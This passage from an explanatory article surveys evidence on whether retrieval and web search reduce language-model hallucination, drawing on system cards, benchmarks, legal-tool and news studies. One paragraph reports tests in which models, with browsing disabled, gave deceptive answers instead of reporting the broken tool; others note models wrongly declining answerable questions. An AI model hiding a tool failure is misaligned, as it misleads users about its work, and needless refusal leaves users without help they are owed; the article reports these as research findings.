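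This reordering would not help with the software fix at rank 420, because the fix never reaches the shortlist. Graph retrieval could help, since it stores explicit links between items. A program can follow a link from the warning to the fix no matter how far apart their embeddings are. But someone has to create the link, and the search has to use it. Murshed found that Graphiti, a graph-based memory for AI agents, correctly marked old facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks.

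AkasicDB, a database from the Korean research university KAIST and the startup GraphAI, combines embedding search, graph links and filters on ordinary tables in one query. The newspaper article *下一代数据库技术展现大幅减少AI“幻觉”潜力* (刘, 2026) reports that accuracy rose by as much as 78% over ordinary RAG, and that a search that had taken up to 21.3 seconds took less than one. The article doesn't give the baseline accuracy or the type of question behind the best-case 78%. That figure also measures accuracy, so it doesn't establish the large reduction in hallucination that the headline suggests. Readers can check these details in the developers' paper, published in the proceedings of a data management conference.

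In agentic RAG, a model that finds the passage about Chan with a date of 2016 can search again for a successor. If the passage has no date, the model may have no reason to do so. Mishra and colleagues warn that errors can compound over repeated searches, because an agent that accepts a wrong passage bases its next queries on it. More searching also can't expose a false passage if nothing else in the store contradicts it.

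## Does retrieval reduce hallucination in practice?

Retrieval reduces hallucination, especially when an answer depends on facts about particular people or things. In OpenAI's tests, access to web search cut the share of false claims in biographies by about three-quarters or more. But products that use retrieval still make many mistakes. Three legal research tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions, and journalists found significant problems in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news.

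### The same model with search on and off

The clearest evidence comes from tests that change only whether a model can look things up. In an early test, reported in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Shuster, Poff and colleagues trained chatbots with and without Wikipedia search. Human judges found far fewer invented facts in the replies of the chatbots that could search. Those chatbots were tiny by today's standards and could recall little on their own, so search could help them a lot.

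OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar comparison with much stronger models. The models wrote biographies of notable people, using prompts from the FActScore benchmark, and detailed answers about concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, using prompts from the LongFact benchmark. Each model did this with and without a browsing tool. OpenAI then had its o3 model list the factual claims in each answer and check them on the web, marking each as true, false or unsure. The table gives the error rates OpenAI measured, first without browsing and then with it.

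| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing lowered the error rate in biographies by 73% to 86%. In explanations of concepts, the largest reduction was 36%, and OpenAI measured a higher error rate for o4-mini with browsing than without it. This roughly fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays, since a biography is full of similarly arbitrary facts. A model can work out more of a concept's explanation from general knowledge, and the models made few errors there even without browsing.

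Using a better model helped about as much as adding search. On biographies, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without search (3.7%) than o3 made with it (5.7%). Search also narrowed the gaps between models. On biographies, o4-mini was much less reliable than o3 without search but slightly more reliable with it.

Even at an error rate of 1% per claim, a biography with 50 claims has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of containing at least one error, if the errors are independent. The rates also don't count omissions. A model can lower its share of false claims by correcting them or by leaving out details it can't confirm, and a reader who needs those details may not be better off.

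Newer comparisons of this kind are scarce. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) relays a report by the news site Mashable that GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, and a lower rate with web browsing. In 2026 OpenAI switched to other tests. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe tests based on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error. These tests measured whether a new model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

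While building the FACTS benchmark, Google's researchers made a small comparison using questions they wrote that need one fact to find another, such as "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse?" According to Cheng and colleagues, Gemini models of the time answered 30% of these correctly with search off and 38% with search on. That is a much smaller gain than in OpenAI's biographies, perhaps because the model has to get two lookups right. The scores count only correct answers, so it's unclear from them how many of the rest were wrong and how many were refusals.

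A search tool can also cause a new kind of hallucination when it breaks. OpenAI gave models questions that required browsing, then disabled the tool or made it return error codes. The correct response was to report the problem. OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. In a similar test in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where every call to the browsing tool returned an error, GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 9.1% of the time. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention a missing search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. These tests measure candour more than knowledge, but they matter for any product that depends on an outside database, because the database will sometimes be unavailable.

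### When a model checks the facts

All of OpenAI's error rates depend on another model's judgement. To check a grader of this kind, OpenAI asked people to assess claims from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, so its accuracy may be higher than 75%. The check also used different prompts from the biography test. Still, disagreement over a quarter of claims is large compared with error rates of a few per cent.

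Grading errors don't simply cancel out when the same grader scores both conditions. Suppose the true share of false claims is 3% without search and 0.5% with it. Suppose also that the grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 0.5% of true ones. It will then report

- without search: 0.80 × 3% + 0.005 × 97% ≈ 2.9%
- with search: 0.80 × 0.5% + 0.005 × 99.5% ≈ 0.9%

The true reduction is 83%, but the measured one is only 69%. With search on, more than half of the reported errors are false alarms. For very accurate models, a grader like this would make search look less useful than it is.

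A shared source could have the opposite effect, because the grader checks claims on the web, where a browsing model also finds them. If both use the same mistaken page, the grader will approve the error. A model answering from memory is less likely to make that mistake, so the grader may miss more errors in answers written with browsing. OpenAI's figures don't show which effect is larger, but neither seems likely to account for all of the fall from 24.2% to 5.7%.

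### Web search and stored embeddings

Browsing tests retrieval in general, so its results don't show that a company would get the same benefit from putting its own documents in a vector database. A model with a browser can rephrase a query, open a page, follow its links and search again, and the search engine behind it may use word matching, embeddings, links between pages and records of what people click.

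To answer that question, researchers have to keep the language model and documents the same and change only the search method. Wang and colleagues did this in the index comparison described earlier and found differences of less than three points. Strich and colleagues compared a wider range of methods.

Those experiments measured correct answers, but hallucination depends on how often the model gives a false answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose one search method leads to 75 correct answers, 20 admissions of ignorance and 5 false answers out of 100, and another leads to 77 correct answers and 23 false ones. The second method is more accurate but leads to over four times as many false answers. A fair test of whether embeddings reduce hallucination would report all three outcomes separately for each search method.

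### FACTS scores with and without search

FACTS, the set of benchmarks for which Google's researchers wrote those two-step questions, reports some of these outcomes, though for different models using the same search engine. When Cheng and colleagues published it in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score. It scored 76.4% when answering from memory, 83.8% with search and 69.0% on keeping to a supplied document.

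The three scores come from different questions, so we can't conclude from them that search added seven points or that documents made the model worse.

The memory test has 2,104 short questions, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. All the answers are in Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had failed to answer. The search test has 1,884 questions, many of which require several facts. Answering one of them requires adding three boxers' birth years. In the document test, the model must write a long answer based only on a text of up to 32,000 tokens, so it can lose credit for a true statement that isn't in the text.

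Cheng and colleagues chose the search questions in a way that would distort even a direct comparison. They removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search, so its score without search on the remaining questions should be close to zero. With search, it scored 60.0%. That gap is a poor measure of the benefit of search in ordinary use, which includes questions the model can already answer.

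The search scores are more useful for comparing models, because every model used the same search engine, Brave. Subtracting correct answers and refusals from 100% gives the share of wrong answers:

| Model with search | Correct | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 65.0% | 26.9% | 8.1% |
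| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 3.7% | 31.7% |

Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-4.1 gave almost the same number of correct answers, but GPT-4.1 gave about four times as many wrong ones. GPT-4.1 nearly always answered, while Claude 4.1 Opus declined more than a quarter of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, but both Claude models gave fewer false answers. These models are all old now, but the comparison still shows that the effect of retrieval on hallucination depends heavily on what a model does when its search is inconclusive.

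### Recall has improved too

Models have also become much better at answering from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. At launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

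The 2025 browsing results may not hold for current models. On the biographies, search removed 18.5 errors per hundred claims for o3 but only 2.7 for gpt-5-thinking, which had memorised more facts and so made fewer mistakes for search to correct. The benefit should shrink less for facts that no model could have memorised, such as yesterday's news or a company's internal records.

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, described earlier, mostly reflects how willing a model is to guess. On the September 2026 version of *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. A small model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question, but few people would find it useful.

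Even without retrieval, developers face a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Anthropic reports that, when answering from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower. Users might prefer Mythos 5.1 if they can check its answers, and Mythos 5 otherwise.

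### Legal research tools

Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented, so lawyers have a strong reason to want retrieval. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal database companies, sell AI tools that search their own collections before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study for which they wrote just over 200 questions. Some were general research questions, some concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, some asked for simple facts about a case, and others contained a false premise to test whether the tool would correct it.

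The researchers labeled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and separately labeled whether its citations supported it. An answer was "misgrounded" if it cited a real source that didn't support the claim, and "ungrounded" if it cited nothing for a key claim. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. This is stricter than counting only false statements, since a correct statement of the law also counts if the cited case doesn't support it. That seems reasonable for lawyers, because a judge will look up the cases they cite.

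Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but Lexis+ AI was more useful. It gave accurate, supported answers to 65% of the questions, while more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, hallucinated on 33%, and GPT-4, without access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. The products' lower rates suggest that retrieval helps, but the products also differed from GPT-4 in their prompts and other software, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone.

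Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both objected to the study. For the first version, the researchers had access to Ask Practical Law AI but not to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters said Practical Law was the wrong product for questions about case law, and then gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Practical Law. The company said the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, which were based on how customers used it. LexisNexis said its promise covered the linked citations and didn't mean that every answer would be perfect.

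Thomson Reuters's objection to the questions was reasonable. The researchers chose many of them to expose weaknesses, so a lawyer asking routine questions might see fewer errors. But the company's figure came from its own tests, which outsiders couldn't repeat. LexisNexis's defence also leaves most of the problem unsolved, because a link to a real case doesn't help users much if the case doesn't say what the answer claims.

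The tests took place in 2024, and the models behind such products have improved a great deal since. More recent benchmarks also test more than short answers. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, created by the legal AI company Harvey, agents complete whole pieces of legal work across 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. In the current version, Artificial Analysis has three judges check the work against the source documents. Work with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to a law firm's standard than an average over many claims.

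### News answers

News is a natural use for retrieval because a model can't have memorised events that happened after its training. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, organised by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same news questions in 14 languages, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists then judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

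They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Some assistants still named Francis as the current pope after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

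The 45% can include answers that are entirely true but credit the wrong outlet, so it isn't a hallucination rate, although it is often quoted as one. The 20% is closer to what most people mean by hallucination, though it also includes outdated facts. The broadcasters used free versions of the assistants in mid-2025, so paid versions and newer models may do better. In an earlier test by the BBC alone, 51% of answers had significant problems. In the larger study, the share for the BBC's own questions fell to 37%.

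The study didn't test assistants without search, so it can't show how much retrieval helped. Without search, an assistant could only have refused most of these questions or guessed. The outdated answers show that an assistant with web access can still give outdated answers if it doesn't search or relies on an old page.

### Do the citations support the answers?

A citation lets readers check an answer, but only if it leads to a source that supports the claim. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023) proposed two measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. If an answer has four factual sentences and its citations fully support two of them, recall is 50%. If four of its five citations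 support their sentences, precision is 80%.

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" tested four search products and found that, on average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall) and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision). An unsupported sentence may still be true, so these figures measure grounding in sources, not truth. The products are also several generations old.

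Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) set an easier task in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study for Columbia University's Tow Center. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. Lexical retrieval suits matching exact excerpts, whereas a system that searches mainly by meaning may return a different article on the same story. The study can't show whether that happened, because the companies don't disclose how their search works.

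Models often get citations wrong when they cite from memory. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* reports that the researcher Akari Asai found errors in 39% of GPT-5's scientific citations when it had no internet access. That was half as many as GPT-4o, but still far too many for a bibliography. Retrieval can eliminate invented references, because a program that copies references from a database of real papers can't cite a paper that isn't in it. The program can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, which Magesh and colleagues called misgrounding. Finding that error requires reading the source.

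### Why the rates can't be ranked together

The same model can have very different hallucination rates. All the figures in this table are for gpt-5-thinking and come from OpenAI's August 2025 results, including its tests on real ChatGPT conversations.

| Test | Search | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | on | Wrong claims | 0.7% |
| Biographies | on | Wrong claims | 1.0% |
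| Biographies | off | Wrong claims | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT conversations | on | Claims with a minor or major error | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT conversations | on | Responses with at least one major error | 4.8% |
| SimpleQA (short, difficult questions) | off | Questions answered wrongly | 40% |

The highest rate is nearly sixty times the lowest. Search explains only part of that difference, because SimpleQA's questions are hard and people mostly ask ChatGPT easier ones. In a later comparison that *GPT‑5.2* relays, the rate for GPT-5 Thinking is 16.8%.

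The choice of denominator can even reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. If the models declined the rest, the same answers give three different pairs of rates:

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
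| All questions | 40% | 26% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 42% | 54% |
| Responses that weren't correct | 89% | 33% |

The last row uses Artificial Analysis' definition. By that measure the small model looks far more reliable, but the answers it gives are more likely to be wrong. The middle row matters most to a user reading a confident reply. Someone choosing a model for a system that passes unanswered questions to a person might prefer the first row.

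Hallucination rates also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law and current events. That figure and the much higher rates for legal tools (17% to 33%) and news (45%) could all be right. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that error rates are far lower per claim than per response, because most responses contain many claims. If a legal answer makes 20 independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer has about an 18% chance of containing an error. The legal and news studies also used human judges, counted faulty sources and tested older products.

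Test designers also choose questions for different purposes. OpenAI's August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports results on prompts selected because hallucination was especially likely, including difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on them than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI states that the absolute error rates don't reflect ordinary use, so they are useful for comparing the two models but not for estimating how often ChatGPT is wrong.

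Comparisons between models can mislead when the questions come from past failures, as in the tests based on errors that users reported. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If it gets a question right half the time, and researchers keep only the conversations in which it was wrong, it will appear to correct half of its errors when they run it again. A newer model that knows no more would show the same apparent improvement. To avoid this, researchers can generate fresh answers from both models and include questions that the older one got right.

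## Why do models still answer wrongly after retrieval?

Sometimes the retrieved text lacks the answer and the model guesses. Sometimes the answer is there, but the model misreads it or follows another passage that is false or concerns a slightly different question. Retrieving text that lacks the answer can also lead a model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have said it didn't know.

### Was the text enough?

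Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient for a question if it supports a plausible answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory's Room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, but one that only explains what a 404 error means is insufficient, even though it is on the right subject.

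Sufficient text can be false. The CERN story is a myth, according to Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the Web there. The definition allows false text because a program has to judge the text before anyone knows the right answer. It is stricter in other ways. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but the text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Text that contradicts itself is also insufficient.

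Combining this test with what the model does gives six cases.

| | Correct answer | No answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient text | The model used the text or already knew | Too cautious | The model misread the text, or the text was false |
| Insufficient text | The model already knew, or guessed well | Right, unless the model knew the answer | The model guessed or the text misled it |

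Sometimes the sources cover only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on such questions, where a model should answer the part that is covered and decline the rest.

To sort large numbers of questions, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each text, using a prompt with instructions and one worked example. Its ratings agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 question-text pairs. Checking whether the text contains the correct answer agreed with the labels 81% of the time, and it requires already knowing that answer.

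The table shows how several models did on the human-labelled pairs, in per cent.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | No answer | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

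Each half covers only 50 to 65 questions, so small differences mean little. But the models clearly failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made almost all its errors when the text was insufficient, so better search would have helped it most. Gemma was wrong on a quarter of the questions even when the text was sufficient.

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it. Part of that drop is intended, since retrieval lets the model answer more questions. Gemma's results are stronger evidence of harm. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text.

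The 10.2% error rate is for a whole test set, while the 66.1% is only for the questions on which search failed, which are probably harder. Difficulty can explain only part of the rise. In each of the three test sets, at least 22.6% of the questions came with insufficient text. Even if all of Gemma's wrong answers without text had been on those questions, its error rate on them would have been at most 10.2/0.226, or about 45%. The rest of the rise to 66.1% must come from adding the text.

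### Do newer models know when to stop?

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 more recent models on questions about the video game Minecraft. They gave the search program a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025, then wrote 300 questions about things added to the wiki later. One question is how many points of protection copper horse armour gives. The answer is 4, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour.

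Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour isn't a recognised item and so gives 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen3's reply a premise denial and count it as a failure, because an item can exist without appearing on an old page.

Without retrieval, the models said they didn't know on 17.1% of these questions. With one search, that rose to 56.4%, which looks like the opposite of what Joren and colleagues found. One reason may be that the older models often abstained without text, so retrieval could reduce abstention a lot, while the newer ones seldom abstained. Retrieved text may also make missing information easier to notice, such as a fifth kind of armour when a page lists only four.

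Letting the models request up to two more searches lowered the share to 46.4%. On 700 questions that the wiki could answer, it raised accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with how often it answered that it didn't know.

Few of those 27 models were among the most capable. *EarthRecord* (2026) includes stronger ones, but its questions are about satellite images, not retrieved passages. It asked 12 questions that couldn't be answered from the images, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 35 of 36 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in all 36, and Gemini 3 Flash in 5. But GPT-6.1 Sol also declined in 46.3% of runs on a group of answerable questions, compared with 8.1% for GPT-6 Sol. It declined 19 questions in all three runs, and Opus 5.5 answered 6 of these correctly every time.

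Retrieval can also make models too cautious. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that models did worse when given the top five search results than when given none. When the right document was missing from those five, two Qwen models treated the results as the whole record and declined to answer, although they could answer some of the same questions from memory.

### Copying the wrong patient's report

Medical images give a clear view of what a model takes from retrieved text, because the image shows one patient and the text describes others. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, had LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, write reports on 100 chest X-rays under three conditions:

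- the image alone
- the image and the reports of the three most similar X-rays from other patients
- the image and three reports chosen to describe different diseases

The findings in each report were scored with clinical F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a report includes most of the true findings and few false ones.

| Condition | Clinical F1 | Reports with an unsupported finding | Reports with an unsupported finding that was in the retrieved text |
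|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.201 | 32% | 0% |
| Similar reports | 0.402 | 80% | 76% |
| Mismatched reports | 0.043 | 98% | 98% |

Comparing the first two conditions shows the total effect of an ordinary search. That effect could come from the radiologists' writing style in the three extra reports, from the findings, or from both. The third condition keeps the style but changes the findings. F1 then fell to about a fifth of its level with the image alone, so style can't account for the gain from similar reports. That gain depended on the other patients having the same medical conditions as this one.

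Idoko and colleagues call a finding a retrieval-induced hallucination if it appears in the generated report and in a retrieved one, but not in the radiologist's own report on the X-ray. Some findings would meet that definition by chance. To estimate how many, they compared the reports written from the image alone with the retrieved reports that the model hadn't seen. The rate was 18%, far below 76% and 98%.

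The model also copied wording from the retrieved text. When it was given similar reports, 95% of the reports it wrote contained at least eight consecutive words that were in the retrieved text but not in the radiologist's report. One copied phrase, "right breast is absent", came from another patient's history.

F1 doubled even though the share of reports with an unsupported finding rose from 32% to 80%. The model missed most true findings when it had only the image, and the similar reports supplied some of them. Healthy patients don't benefit in this way because they have no true findings to miss. In one case with no disease, the model correctly reported nothing from the image alone, but it reported a false lung lesion when given similar reports and six false findings when given mismatched ones.

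LLaVA-1.5 is an old model that doesn't specialize in radiology, and the 100 X-rays came from only 27 patients. A better model might copy less. The experiment still shows that an average score can hide the harm, and that testing a system only with good search results misses the case where it is most dangerous.

### Passages that compete

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, compared different kinds of misleading passage on the same 959 multiple-choice questions. For example, if the question is what California's minimum wage was on January 1, 2015, the correct passage gives $9. Two misleading passages suggest $10, one by stating a true fact about the wrong year and the other by stating a falsehood about the right year.

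The six models tested had between 8 and 32 billion parameters. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly without a passage, and gives the share on which it switched to the wrong answer the passage suggested.

| Misleading passage | Alone | After the correct passage | Before the correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 2016 it was $10" (true, wrong year) | 29.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
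| "In 2015 it was $10" (false) | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

When the model received only the false passage, which conflicted with its parametric knowledge, it usually gave the passage's answer. No fixed rule would solve this, because the model may be unable to distinguish a false passage from a genuine update. A model that always answered from memory would still answer "Tokyo" to the question about the latest Olympics, however many passages about Paris it received.

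The true passage about the wrong year is a distractor. It is consistent with the model's stored knowledge, yet such passages changed 29.3% of answers on average. The average falls to 20.6% without OLMo-2-13B, which was much easier to distract than the other models. When Wang and colleagues asked the models separately whether such passages applied to the question, the models correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time. Even when a model had answered no, it chose the passage's answer on 20.3% of the questions.

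When the correct and the false passage appeared together, their order made a nearly tenfold difference. The passages came after the question, so the first one was also the closest to it, and the test can't separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being closest to the question. Search programs usually put their best match first. If that match is false, a correct passage in second place may not prevent a wrong answer.

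When retrieved sources conflict, the right response depends on whether anything can resolve the conflict. *EviBench* (2026), a test on product information, requires a model to abstain and name both sources when they disagree about the same fact and nothing settles which is right. But in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models relied on one source and didn't compare it with the others. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction, but it also wrongly declined to answer more often than any other model.

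Long inputs cause errors in two ways. A model may overlook a passage buried among others, a problem called "lost in the middle". Extra passages may also give it more material to build a wrong answer from. Thakur and colleagues found that models answered "I don't know" less often with ten passages than with five. Joren and colleagues found that the text was sufficient to answer the question modestly more often at 6,000 tokens than at 2,000, but hardly more often at 10,000 than at 6,000. Past some length, then, more text adds distractors but hardly any evidence. This is consistent with Bennani's earlier finding that answers got worse beyond about 2,500 tokens, although that test used a small model.

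### Citations that played no part in the answer

A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model's answer also depended on the source. A student who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can write it down and look up a reference afterwards. The reference will be correct, but it won't have influenced the answer.

If an editor corrects a passage, a system that bases its answer on the passage will change its answer, while one that answers from memory and attaches a matching citation will keep giving the old one. Before the correction, a reader can't tell the two systems apart by checking whether the source supports the claim, because it supports both answers.

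Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on a source by removing the source. *Sufficient Context* reports that leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when given insufficient text, so a correct answer often didn't come from the text alone. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Claude models still gave the expected answer to data analysis questions 77% of the time after researchers withdrew the evidence. Adding the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" reduced this to 31%. The models could often recognise that the evidence was missing, but mostly did so only when they were offered that option.

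Removing a passage to test whether the model used it can also mislead, because the model may know the answer from memory. In *MisleadQA*, Qwen3-32B answered 512 questions correctly from memory and all 512 correctly with the right passage. Removing the passage changed nothing, so that test would miss the passage's influence. When Wang and colleagues gave the model a false passage, it switched to the false answer on 85% of those questions. It was evidently reading the passages, even though it could answer correctly without them. Changing a passage is therefore a better test than removing it. A model's own account of its reasoning can't replace either test because, as *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out, the stated reasoning need not be what determines the answer.

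### Getting a model to abstain

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore irrelevant passages. Wang and colleagues told their models to use only passages that applied to the question and to abstain if none did. When the models had only the true passage about the wrong year, this instruction cut distracted answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, but abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9% and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. Abstaining was the instructed response in this case, since the passage didn't apply. But the instruction also reduced correct answers from 98.7% to 91.3% when the models had the right passage.

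Instructions to abstain also work much better when evidence is missing than when it is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that small models that reliably abstained when evidence was missing still answered in up to 74% of cases when given one fluent but wrong passage.

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain less and answer wrongly more often. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answers in a fifth of them with "I don't know". On questions that combine several facts, the model then abstained about 2% of the time, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Later methods do increase abstention. Thakur and colleagues found that one of them, Trust-Align, raised correct abstention in a small model from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could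 have answered from the wiki, so it had mostly become more likely to abstain in general.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, object to rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, as such training does, because the model learns which questions it can answer rather than whether the passages support the answer. They propose checking the passages before the model writes anything. Their program scores whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model finds the passages sufficient together, then combines the three scores. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, it ranked the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 50% for guessing.

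Refusing to answer whenever such a check fails would discard the correct answers that models give even when the text is insufficient. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the check with the model's confidence and let the operator choose how much risk to accept. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percentage points at best, and on some question sets it did no better than confidence alone.

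Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, go further and define sufficiency by the model's success. They give a model the same question with different sets of evidence, have it answer each version many times, and record how often it is right. They then train it to predict that rate before it answers. If a model is right in 2 of 10 attempts with one of three necessary paragraphs and in 9 of 10 with all three, its confidence should be 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

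The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. On questions that need three facts, training lowered it from 0.182 to 0.092 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.184 to 0.134 for Kimi K2.6. For Kimi, just rescaling the original confidence lowered it to 0.142. The method needs training questions with known answers, and its targets apply only to the model that produced them.

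Chen and colleagues treat sufficiency as depending only on the passages, while Li and colleagues treat it as also depending on the particular model that reads them. Chen's view suits a system whose answers must rest on a source, such as a legal research tool. If a system only needs to answer correctly, whether from the text or from memory, Li's view suits it.

A system can search again instead of abstaining. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that lists what is missing from the retrieved text and then searches for it. In Google's own test, it answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly. All of those questions had answers in the store, so the test can't show what happens when there is no answer to find, which is when extra searches did harm in the Minecraft test.

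### Checking and repairing the answer

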